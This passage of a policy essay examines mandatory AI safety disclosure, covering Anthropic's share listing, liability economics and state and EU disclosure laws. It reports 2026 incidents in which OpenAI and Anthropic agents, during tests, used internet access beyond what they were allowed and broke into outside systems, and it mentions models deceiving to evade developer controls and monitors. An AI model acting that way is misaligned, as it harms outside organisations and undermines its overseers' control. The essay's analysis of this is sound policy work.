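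In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the prospectus plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. He also highlights Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve its own AI. Someone worried about loss of control would see that plan as a major source of risk, but an investor would also see it as the reason to expect growth.

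### What moved the shares

Investors bought anyway. Before the sale, bankers were reporting orders for nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn*. If investors behind four-fifths of those orders had withdrawn over safety, the shares would still have sold out. (Investors often ask for more shares than they want in a popular offering, so real demand was probably lower.)

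Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 that it had announced a week earlier. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*, puts the company's value at that price at $1.5 trillion. The sale raised $81.3 billion, or $93.5 billion once the banks had used their option to sell extra shares. The price then moved a great deal:

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Other news |
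|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Closed at $97.17 | US share indexes at seven-month lows |
| 20 November | About $85 during the morning | Heavy falls in AI and chip shares |
| 23–27 November | Closed below $83 twice, then recovered to about $92 | Technology shares recovered on the 27th |
| 3 December | Closed at $121.04 | Baird, an investment bank, had set a target of $125 that week |

No obvious change in Anthropic's safety preceded its share price's fall below $83 or rise to $121. Infobae's *Anthropic cerró su primera semana en bolsa* (2026) links the early swings to the wider technology market and reports that investors were uneasy about spending commitments of about $901 billion through 2045. Baird's analysts recommended the shares because they expect AI adoption and spending to be strong in 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start*.

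Traders reacted more clearly to news about growth before the listing. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter, slower than before, and Mowshowitz estimates that the company's value on prediction markets fell by about 4% on the news. He thinks it would have fallen further if traders had not already known that the company's models were going through a difficult period.

The high share price shows that investors thought the expected profits outweighed whatever losses they feared, but it doesn't show that they ignored the warnings. They might have paid $100 a share for the same company without the danger. The prospectus also contained little news about catastrophic risk, which Anthropic had discussed for years, and there was no earlier market price to compare.

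Hamilton's method can't settle the question yet either. Estimating how a share normally moves with the market usually takes months of prices, and Anthropic's shares had traded for only ten days by 3 December. A better test would need a surprising safety figure published on a day without other important news. Researchers could then compare Anthropic's abnormal return with those of its competitors. They would also have to determine whether investors were reacting to the danger or to lost sales. If a developer announces a pause because its model is unsafe and its shares fall by 5%, investors may be punishing it for the unsafe model or for the pause, and punishing the pause would discourage caution.

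Even investors who wanted a safer Anthropic would have limited power over it. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a company that owns a special share, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can choose and remove most of the directors. Ordinary shareholders can lower the share price by selling, which would matter to a company with so much computing to pay for, but they cannot outvote the founders. The same arrangement also weakens investor pressure against safety, because it lets the founders spend money on safety when shareholders would prefer growth.

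OpenAI offers less evidence because it is still private. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive called this an "ill-advised moment" to go public and gave safety and alignment work as the reason. In November its president, Greg Brockman, thought the company would probably be ready to go public in 2027. OpenAI was raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the incidents and pauses had not shut it out of the capital market, although one valuation doesn't show what investors would have paid without them.

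### Whether share sales should wait for legislation

The opinion article in Common Dreams that calls for share sales to wait for a licensing law bases its case on limited liability. It argues that governments limit shareholders' losses to what they invested on the understanding that insurance, regulation or compensation will cover harm to others. Nobody can compensate the victims of an existential catastrophe, so the article calls for regulators to act before a model is released.

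It also argues that listing would make later regulation harder, because once pension funds own the shares, millions of households will have a stake in opposing any slowdown. Anthropic's computing contracts also discourage a slowdown. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month under its arrangements with SpaceXAI once all the capacity is available. If Anthropic had to keep paying, a pause that left this capacity idle for three months would cost it more than $9 billion.

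The SEC can delay a share sale but cannot block one on the grounds that the business is dangerous, so the article asked Congress for a moratorium until a new law was in place. Anthropic's shares began trading without a moratorium. The argument still applies to OpenAI, though it is weakest on the contracts. Anthropic signed them while it was private, and its private investors had as much reason as public ones to dislike a pause.

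Strauss and O'Reilly reach nearly the opposite conclusion about listings, since they want large developers to be subject to the SEC's reporting rules. A 2012 law made those rules easier to avoid by raising the number of shareholders at which a company must register from 500 to 2,000, and Strauss and O'Reilly want to reverse such changes. Anthropic's listing supports part of their case, because investors and the public can now read about its losses, its computing contracts and its founders' voting power, while OpenAI does not have to publish a comparable document.

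Listing also gives shareholders a stronger right to sue. If a prospectus contains an important false statement, or omits an important fact that the rules require, investors can generally recover losses from the company without proving it meant to deceive them. But nearly 70,000 words of warnings make it harder for them to claim they didn't know about the danger. A listed company must also hire auditors, who give an opinion on its accounts. They would check what Anthropic spent on protecting its model weights only as part of its costs, and would not test whether the protection works.

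## Harms to people who are neither customers nor investors

An accurate AI card helps buyers who do not know how safe a model is, but it has much less effect when buyers have no financial reason to care because the danger falls on someone else. People can know how much soot a power station produces and still buy its electricity if the soot lands on another town. This is the strongest objection to relying on disclosure, because most victims of an attack on a power grid or of an engineered disease would never have bought a model or owned a share in its developer.

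### A safeguard worth having that nobody buys

In a hypothetical example, a developer can spend $200 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 3% to 2%. That reduces the expected loss by 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, so the safeguard is worth $300 million more to society than it costs.

If the disaster happened, courts would make the developer pay for a fifth of the harm, so the safeguard would save it $100 million in expected damages. Customers and investors who read about the safeguard on the card would bring the developer another $60 million through extra sales and cheaper capital. These gains total $160 million, but the safeguard costs $200 million, so the developer declines to adopt it.

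The developer in this example receives only $160 million of a $500 million benefit, and a more accurate card wouldn't change that because nobody lacks information.

The card still does some good. Suppose that without it, customers and investors would have noticed less and rewarded the safeguard with only $20 million. The developer would then have paid at most $120 million for the safeguard, compared with $160 million with the card. Disclosure is therefore enough to get the safeguard adopted if it costs $150 million, but not if it costs $200 million or $400 million, even though society would gain at any of these prices.

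The outcome depends heavily on how much of the harm courts make the developer pay for. With the same $60 million reward, the developer would install the $200 million safeguard if that share exceeded 28%. The $60 million may be an overestimate, because investors would partly be rewarding the expected saving in damages, which the example has already counted.

### Why courts recover only part of the harm

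If developers always had to pay for all the harm they caused, the externality would disappear. The safeguard would save the developer $500 million in damages, so the developer would install it even if no customer had ever seen a card.

Victims have to prove who caused the harm. Someone who attacks a hospital's network might use two chatbots, a stolen password and a manual from the internet, and each chatbot's developer can argue that the attack would have happened without its model. The victims may also have to show that the developer was careless and should be liable for a criminal's decision. Tomei and colleagues count joint causes and damage by hacked AI systems among the difficult liability questions. The developer usually holds the records needed to settle these questions.

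Victims who win their case may still not be paid in full. Because of limited liability, victims of a $50 billion harm can collect at most 40% of their losses from a developer with $20 billion. If they also have only an even chance of winning, they can expect to recover a fifth, the share in the example. A company worth more than a trillion dollars could probably pay the full $50 billion, so the main obstacle for victims of the largest developers is proof, unless the damage reaches trillions.

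Courts could in theory make up for the cases that victims lose by awarding more in the cases they win. If victims win half the time, awards of twice the harm would give the developer the right incentive. But if the harm is $50 billion, the award would be $100 billion, and a developer with $20 billion couldn't pay even the first $50 billion.

Some harms can't be compensated. A court can order a developer to pay for a hospital's new computers and award money to a dead patient's family, but it can't compensate the patient. Small losses can also go uncompensated. If a model's error costs ten million people $20 each, the total is $200 million, but no individual would find it worthwhile to sue. Class actions, in which many victims sue together, partly solve this problem.

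Customers can try to negotiate protection in their contracts with AI developers, but strangers have no such contracts. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities (promises to cover a customer's losses or legal claims) to avoid losing sales. Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe, though Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic has warned it doesn't know whether such limits will hold up. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's network, the people who depend on that network have no contract with the model's developer.

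### Harm before there is a buyer

Customers can refuse to buy a model only once it is for sale, but developers use their models internally before release and never offer some of them for sale.

Charnock and colleagues, whose work on internal use informed one row of the specimen card, want developers to report on four subjects: what their internal models can do, what staff use them for, which safeguards apply, and how the company governs their use. As a start, they suggest four questions that would tell outsiders a lot at little cost or risk to the company:

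- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards does it apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

Only the last question has a numerical answer, so most of the answers would belong in the card's second layer. Charnock and colleagues prefer a regular stand-alone report to a new chapter in the system card, which could leave out internal work that never leads to a product.

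The proposal concedes that outsiders would find these reports hard to verify. Since it was first submitted, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let METR examine their most capable internal models, in the first assessment of this kind to cover several companies.

The proposal also has a gap that matters for the incidents of 2026. It covers only models that do sensitive work for the company, so it arguably excludes a model that is just taking a test. The specimen card has the same gap, because its row on internal use counts days of sensitive work before release. A model that the company never releases wouldn't have a model sheet at all.

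### Three incidents in 2026

In July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never meant to release.

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's Medicare health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the internal agent lacked a public model's usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending.

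Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models gained access to three organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main victims | Hugging Face | Services Australia | Three organisations |
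| Date of incident | From 11 July | 19 June | Earliest in April |
| Developer knew | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July |
| Victim knew | By 16 July | 11 September | 27 July, for the two that Anthropic could reach |
| Public knew | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September | 30 July |
| Effect on sales | Unknown | Unknown | No clear effect |

The damage seems to have been modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models. Hugging Face was still checking whether the attack had affected its customers' data. In the Australian case, the agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information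 Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Anthropic found that, in the most serious of its three cases, a model had reached several hundred rows of a company's data.

When a developer "knew" is debatable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in May an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the staff on call decided the test could continue.

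These dates also show a flaw in the card's row on time to disclosure, which starts counting when the company finds an incident. Anthropic would report six days, although its earliest incident was at least 12 weeks old when the company found it. OpenAI would report one day for Hugging Face and about 43 days for Medicare. The Medicare figure leaves out the nearly eight weeks before OpenAI recorded the breach. If the card also listed the time between an incident and its discovery, a company that searched late would find it harder to look prompt.

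Some of the Australian delay was the government's fault. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had needed time to validate and investigate the facts. OpenAI then emailed a mailbox meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

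There is no good evidence on how sales responded. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* reports that by 30 September more than 1,900 customers had each paid Anthropic at least $1 million over the past year, nearly double the number in April. But that total could include customers that left in August. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, but its models were also going through a difficult period, so the cause is unclear. OpenAI doesn't have to publish its sales.

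The three cases show that a model can harm outsiders without any customer being involved, and that victims may not notice. Services Australia had missed the breach, as had the two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about the hacking only because the companies chose to reveal it. This is fair in Anthropic's case, but Hugging Face had detected the attack on its systems and published an account five days before OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

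The cases can't show how common such incidents are, because they exclude any that went undetected or undisclosed. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that the incidents did not establish an industry pattern, though the risk was no longer hypothetical. The cases also don't show how customers would react to a disaster that killed people.

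These incidents may also make developers' incentives look better than they are. OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own systems as well and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios. That gave the company a selfish reason to improve its defences, which it would not have if its models endangered only strangers.

### Whether competition rewards or punishes care

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, thinks competition makes the problem worse. He describes two companies in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. Company A tests a model for six months, while Company B tests for three and launches first. Company A loses market share, so it cuts its testing to three months, then two, then one. Bores says laboratories are already shortening their safety evaluations.

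A hypothetical example illustrates when publishing comparable safety measures could stop companies from shortening their safety tests. Suppose two companies each earn $1 billion if both test for six months and $900 million if both test for three. If only one tests for three months, it earns $1.4 billion and its competitor earns $500 million. Whatever its competitor does, each company earns $400 million more by choosing the shorter test, so both choose it and each earns $100 million less than if both had tested for six months.

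A card showing how thoroughly each company tested would make the longer test more profitable than the shortcut only if customers and investors paid more than $400 million extra for it. The card might even encourage the shortcut, because a company could see how little testing its competitor had got away with. Charnock and colleagues mention the related risk that a developer will cite others' weaker practices as proof that its own are good enough.

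On a more hopeful view, companies can't compete on safety until somebody measures it. Freedman and Hadfield point out that outsiders have no independent way to tell a developer with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. Charnock and colleagues expect some developers to improve because they want to be seen as "best in class", particularly once a competitor has publicly shown better practices. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) similarly expect scrutiny to push less cautious developers to invest in safety and adopt methods that work elsewhere.

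The events of July support this view to some extent. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and it urged other laboratories to do the same. Meta later disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems. In its account, Anthropic compares itself with OpenAI, stressing that it found the incidents through its own review and that its newest model stopped once it identified its target as real. This was competition over safety, but Anthropic chose the terms of the comparison, which a common card would have made harder.

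Public disclosure would not make customers pay for the difference in safety measures between developers. Reputation can push a company to protect strangers only as far as customers, investors or staff care about those strangers. Bores wants a legal minimum so that a careful company can't lose business to a competitor that tests less than the law requires.

### Figures that help attackers or competitors

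Criminals can use AI cards to choose which model to attack. If one model's safeguards hold out against expert testers for six hours and another's for sixty, an attacker can see which to try first. Publishing the figure is probably still worthwhile because it doesn't reveal how to get past the safeguards, especially if skilled attackers can find the weaker model by trying several.

More detailed disclosures are riskier. Charnock and colleagues distinguish descriptions of how a company trains a model to behave well, which generally reveal no specific weakness, from descriptions of the monitoring systems that detect misbehavior. Describing those systems could help an attacker, or a model with goals its developer didn't intend, evade them, so such details belong in the card's confidential layer.

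Early publication can also harm victims. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had entered. Staff in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready to. A developer that publishes before the victim has fixed the weakness would score better on time to disclosure but might invite a second attack. The card should therefore also show how quickly the company told the victim.

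Disclosure can help competitors as well. A developer that reports a sudden increase in the share of its computing power going to internal models may reveal that it is automating more of its research. Charnock and colleagues worry that other companies would speed up in response. They suggest publishing a less precise summary, or reporting the figure confidentially if even a summary would intensify the race.

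Kolt and colleagues point out that a legal duty to publish safety tests could also discourage companies from testing rigorously. They propose safe harbours, which protect a company from liability arising from what it reports. They also suggest letting developers see one another's safety information only if they contribute their own, and removing company names from some damaging reports. Under a voluntary scheme, developers could pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as they kept reporting in good faith.

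Kolt and colleagues propose sensible ways to spread knowledge of risks, but several would weaken market discipline. The information would go to governments, other developers and independent experts, but not to customers or investors. Even if customers and investors received the incident reports, they couldn't use them to compare companies, because the reports would be anonymous.

A broad safe harbour could also weaken the incentive from the courts. If it cut the expected recovery in the earlier example from a fifth to a tenth, the developer's gain from the safeguard would fall from $160 million to $110 million. A narrower version could stop victims from using the report itself as evidence but let them sue based on anything else they found. That would reassure developers less but preserve more of their liability.

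### Courts, insurers, governments and the public

The best reply to the externality objection is that disclosure can work through lawsuits, insurance, government purchasing and public pressure as well as through customers.

Disclosure could help victims in court. Hugging Face had reported the attack on it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible, and it could hardly have sued OpenAI before learning of OpenAI's role. Comparable figures might also help a court decide whether a company had been careless, for example by showing that its safeguards withstood two hours of expert attack when most developers' withstand 40. In the example, raising the expected recovery from 20% to 30% would make the safeguard worth $210 million to the developer, so it would pay the $200 million the safeguard costs.

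This reply is strongest for moderate harms with an identifiable cause and weaker for disasters that cost more than the developer can pay or that leave nobody to compensate. It also depends on auditors, since the threat of lawsuits encourages companies to disclose less.

Insurance would do less about externalities than its supporters suggest. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers currently have no trusted independent basis for judging catastrophic AI risk, and that independent verification could provide one. This would probably help insurers set prices, but liability insurance covers only what the policyholder legally owes, which may be much less than the harm. In the example, an insurer that covered the developer fully could cut its premium by about $100 million in return for the safeguard. The cut would replace the $100 million the developer would have saved in damages, so its total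 gain would still be $160 million.

The advantage of insurance is that the developer has to pay for the risk in advance. Managers who would ignore a 1% chance of a lawsuit may take an annual bill more seriously. Insurers may not offer enough cover, though, as Anthropic warned in its prospectus.

Catastrophe bonds could help cover losses too large for insurers, but many pay according to a fixed trigger instead of the actual damage. A bond that pays when a cloud service is down for 12 hours would pay nothing after an 11-hour failure, however much that failure cost. Tomei and colleagues illustrate this mismatch with the 2024 CrowdStrike incident, in which a faulty software update disabled computers around the world.

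Government purchasing can discourage some harms that private purchasing can't, because a government also represents the people who might suffer them. An Australian agency choosing a model could ask how many outside organisations a developer's agents had broken into, including during tests, and reject a bidder that refused to answer. This would give the developer a commercial reason to control models it never plans to sell. The agency might still choose the most capable model, though, and the contract might be too small for the developer to care.

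The events of 2026 provide the most support for public pressure. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. According to Information Age, the Medicare breach gave the government more reason to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. In each case, disclosure had an effect because officials had legal powers to investigate or could ask for new ones, so these events are better evidence that disclosure can support regulation than that it can replace it.

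## What happens when the law requires disclosure

A disclosure law falls between a voluntary AI card and a binding safety rule. It lets the state fine a developer for publishing nothing, but not for releasing a model after publishing alarming results about it. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that rely on disclosure by frontier developers. The European Union relies more on disclosure to regulators and adds some duties to reduce risk.

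American legislators arrived at this middle course partly because stricter bills kept failing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones, which resemble what companies already do, became law. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, then signed a much lighter bill, SB 53, a year later. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for its limited scope.

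### What California requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Smaller developers above the computing threshold need only publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, a requirement similar to Perault's fact sheet.

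Other documents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES):

| Document | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | Reviewed at least once a year |
| Report on a new model | Public, with redactions | At or before release |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Cal OES | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Cal OES | Usually every three months |
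| Combined summary of incidents, without company names | Public | Every year from 2027 |

A large developer has to follow its own framework, but it can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. This fills a gap in federal law, since the FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim. But $1 million is very little to the largest developers. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI that much for computing about every 14 minutes once all the capacity is available.

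### The first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, considers how California should carry out the law a year after passing it. Some basic questions were still open in November, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. People who understand these questions are scarce. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Cal OES and another Anthropic.

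The rush to update safety frameworks before legal deadlines suggests that companies publish more when a law is coming. But their documents are still hard to compare, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to run the same tests. CSIS also notes that the public often gets a redacted framework. California requires developers to describe what they redacted and why, as far as security allows, so readers can at least see that something is missing.

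Outsiders also can't judge compliance very well. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the state has no systematic way to check whether developers keep their commitments, so it has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A year without a lawsuit would therefore be weak evidence that every developer had complied.

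The incidents of 2026 exposed a more specific weakness. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published by the Institute for Law & AI alongside its advice to California, explains that SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, model weights that causes death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage
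- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the last category, deception that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, could apply. OpenAI would have had to decide for itself whether the agents' deception met that standard. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer might not have to report that either, unless someone was injured.

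Another problem is that the law counts a model as a frontier model only if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Hugging Face attack came from an internal OpenAI research model, and public information doesn't show whether its training exceeded that threshold. LawAI expects later models below the threshold to outperform today's best, because developers keep getting more from the same computing power.

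Officials learn little even from a reportable incident. The developer must say when it happened, why it counts as critical and whether it arose from internal use, but the rest of its account can be "short and plain". Cal OES cannot use SB 53 to order a technical investigation. The quarterly summaries cover only the risk assessments a developer chooses to carry out, so it can limit what the state learns by assessing risks less thoroughly.

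Newsom has since ordered state agencies to recommend amendments, including a new definition that would cover events like the Hugging Face breach. LawAI wants the law to list observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack by a model or any theft of unreleased weights, and to make developers report them whether or not anyone is harmed. It also wants the law to cover near misses, give Cal OES power to investigate, and require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Requiring these procedures would reduce the advantage that a card gives companies that don't look for incidents.

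### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Developers will publish their safety frameworks, again with redactions, and send individual incident reports to the state. An early version would have required outside evaluations, but CSIS reports that legislators removed this requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added and dropped a similar requirement within a few months in 2025. Both states now require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, but not to use one.

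Like the other two laws, Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to publish a safety framework, but it adds annual independent audits starting in 2028. These should make it harder for a developer to publish good procedures and ignore them. Because auditors check each developer against its own framework, buyers still can't learn from the audits whether one developer's framework is stricter than another's.

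In Europe, regulators can learn much more about a model than the public can. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, but they need to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce severe risks. Martino Lena points out that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Even the AI Office may not be able to compare developers easily, because the code sets out when they must give it information but largely leaves them to decide what is relevant, so a developer can comply while disclosing little.

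The EU's definition of a serious incident is also a poor fit. Legislators wrote it for AI products before they added rules for the underlying models, and it requires harm such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Stolen data might not count as damage to property. The Commission interprets the definition to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but this reading doesn't bind companies or courts.

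OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a software library, including some that tried to steal users' credentials. It hasn't said whether it reported the Australian Medicare breach. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may explain some of this. The EU rules apply to models on the European market, but it is less clear how far they apply to models a company uses only internally. The Hugging Face attack involved both the internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released during the incident. If an attack involved only internal models, the AI Office might have no clear right to a report.

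None of these laws requires comparable safety figures. SB 53 lists subjects that each developer's framework must address, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes these frameworks as "standardized", but two developers can write about cyberattacks under the same heading and run completely different tests. All four regimes therefore test free-form disclosure, not the AI card. If customers ignore the documents published under SB 53, a supporter of the card can fairly reply that nobody has given those customers figures they could compare.

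Another California law, AB 2013, took effect at the same time and comes closest to setting a common format. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data under twelve topics, including the sources, the number of data points and whether the data includes personal information. The summaries describe how companies build models, not how safe the models are. But the law has led to the first important court case on compulsory AI disclosures.

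### How far the US Constitution lets a state go

When a government makes a company publish something, it compels the company to speak, and the First Amendment limits its power to do so. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests, two of which take their names from Supreme Court cases:

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
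|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | The company must state purely factual and uncontroversial commercial information | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | The duty directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Noncommercial speech | The duty is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

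Most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer* and few survive strict scrutiny, so a case may depend mainly on which test the judge chooses.

Perault expects courts to strike down many proposed AI disclosure requirements. He relies on two rulings against California by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. One of them, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), concerned a requirement that online businesses report on the risks their services posed to children. The court classed these reports as "subjective opinions" and applied strict scrutiny, in a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024) on Eric Goldman's blog. Perault adds that the ruling covers reports that only the government sees, so keeping the reports confidential would not save such a requirement.

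The second case, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, concerned a law requiring large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A lower court had treated the requirement as a factual question about existing policies. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because a company that answers has to reveal its opinion on what counts as hate speech and whether to moderate it.

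The social media law also required companies to report numbers, such as how many posts they had flagged in each category, and the court treated this requirement as part of the same problem. A count is therefore not necessarily neutral. If a card required developers to report how many "extremist" answers their models gave, the number would depend on a politically disputed definition.

Sokhansanj and Arnold give the best contrary reading. They accept that the law has become less predictable but think transparency laws can survive if legislators draft them carefully. In their view, a law should require companies to disclose facts tied to a product that people can use, without making them adopt the government's view of a contested issue. The Knight First Amendment Institute goes further, arguing that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that require companies to give users accurate information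 about commercial products.

Later rulings have mostly favoured this approach. The Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) held that an Oregon law requiring disclosure of economic information about particular drugs on the market concerned commercial speech. In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block AB 2013. He thought the disclosures would help people decide which model to use or rely on and were therefore commercial speech, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

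Bernal gave California only part of what it wanted. He applied *Central Hudson* instead of the more lenient *Zauderer*, and warned that xAI might still win as the case developed. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's arguments when the Ninth Circuit heard its appeal on 18 November.

The most useful precedent for an AI card is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a ruling on greenhouse gas disclosure from nine days earlier. California had told companies with revenue above $1 billion to publish their emissions, and those above $500 million to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let California demand figures for a company's own emissions and those from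 the energy it buys. But it found that the state probably could not demand figures for emissions by suppliers and customers, whose data the company does not hold, or make companies predict how climate change would affect them.

### What this means for the rows of a card

None of these cases concerned an AI safety test, so any application to the specimen card is a prediction. The closest parallels suggest the following:

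| Possible entry | Closest parallel | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks" | A company's own emissions | Probably allowed |
| Number of times the company's agents broke into outside systems | A company's own emissions | Probably allowed |
| Number of "extremist" answers | Reports on hate speech | Doubtful |
| Harm that strangers do with copies of a downloadable model | Emissions by suppliers and customers | Probably blocked |
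| "The risk of a catastrophe is low" | Reports on climate risk | Probably blocked |

The rulings therefore support Perault on forecasts but not on test results. They also don't support Perault on incident counts, as long as the law defines an incident by what happened. LawAI's list of observable events would help with that definition and make reports more useful.

A few rows are harder to classify because they do not describe anything for sale. Time spent using a model internally is a fact, but it does not help customers compare products if they can never buy that model. Safety spending and the security of model weights describe the company, so a state would have to argue that investors need this information, as California did with emissions. The emissions ruling was 2–1, and National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* reports that Judge Bennett, in partial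 dissent, did not think company-level figures become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. His view would put the company sheet at more legal risk than the model sheet.

Compulsory warnings are harder to defend in court than compulsory numbers. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are warier of disclosures that make a product look harmful. Courts have struck down compulsory cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger, although the Ninth Circuit upheld a notice about radiation from mobile phones. In the San Francisco restaurant experiment, an alert for the worst performers seemed to affect buyers more than a bare score. Developers and scientists may well disagree about whether a score is dangerous, and if they do, the most effective version of the card, one with an alert, could be the hardest to defend. A private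 rating body could add the alert instead, since no one would be compelling it to.

SB 53 may face more legal difficulty than a card of plain figures would, because a safety framework includes a company's judgements about which risks are serious and how to respond. The law reduces this difficulty by calling for summaries of assessments a developer has already made. LawAI wants to replace the quarterly summaries with compulsory reports on every category of catastrophic risk, including whether a model is likely to reach a dangerous capability. Those reports would give officials better information, but they would be more like the climate-risk reports that the court found California probably couldn't require.

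In the climate case, the court also identified less restrictive ways for California to achieve its aims. One was to regulate emissions directly. On this reasoning, a state might find it easier to order an AI developer to reduce a risk than to make it publish an opinion about that risk, although supporters of disclosure usually present disclosure as the lighter option. The court also said the state could itself estimate suppliers' and customers' emissions. For AI, a public agency could test models already on sale and publish the scores, which would avoid compelled speech and give every developer the same test.

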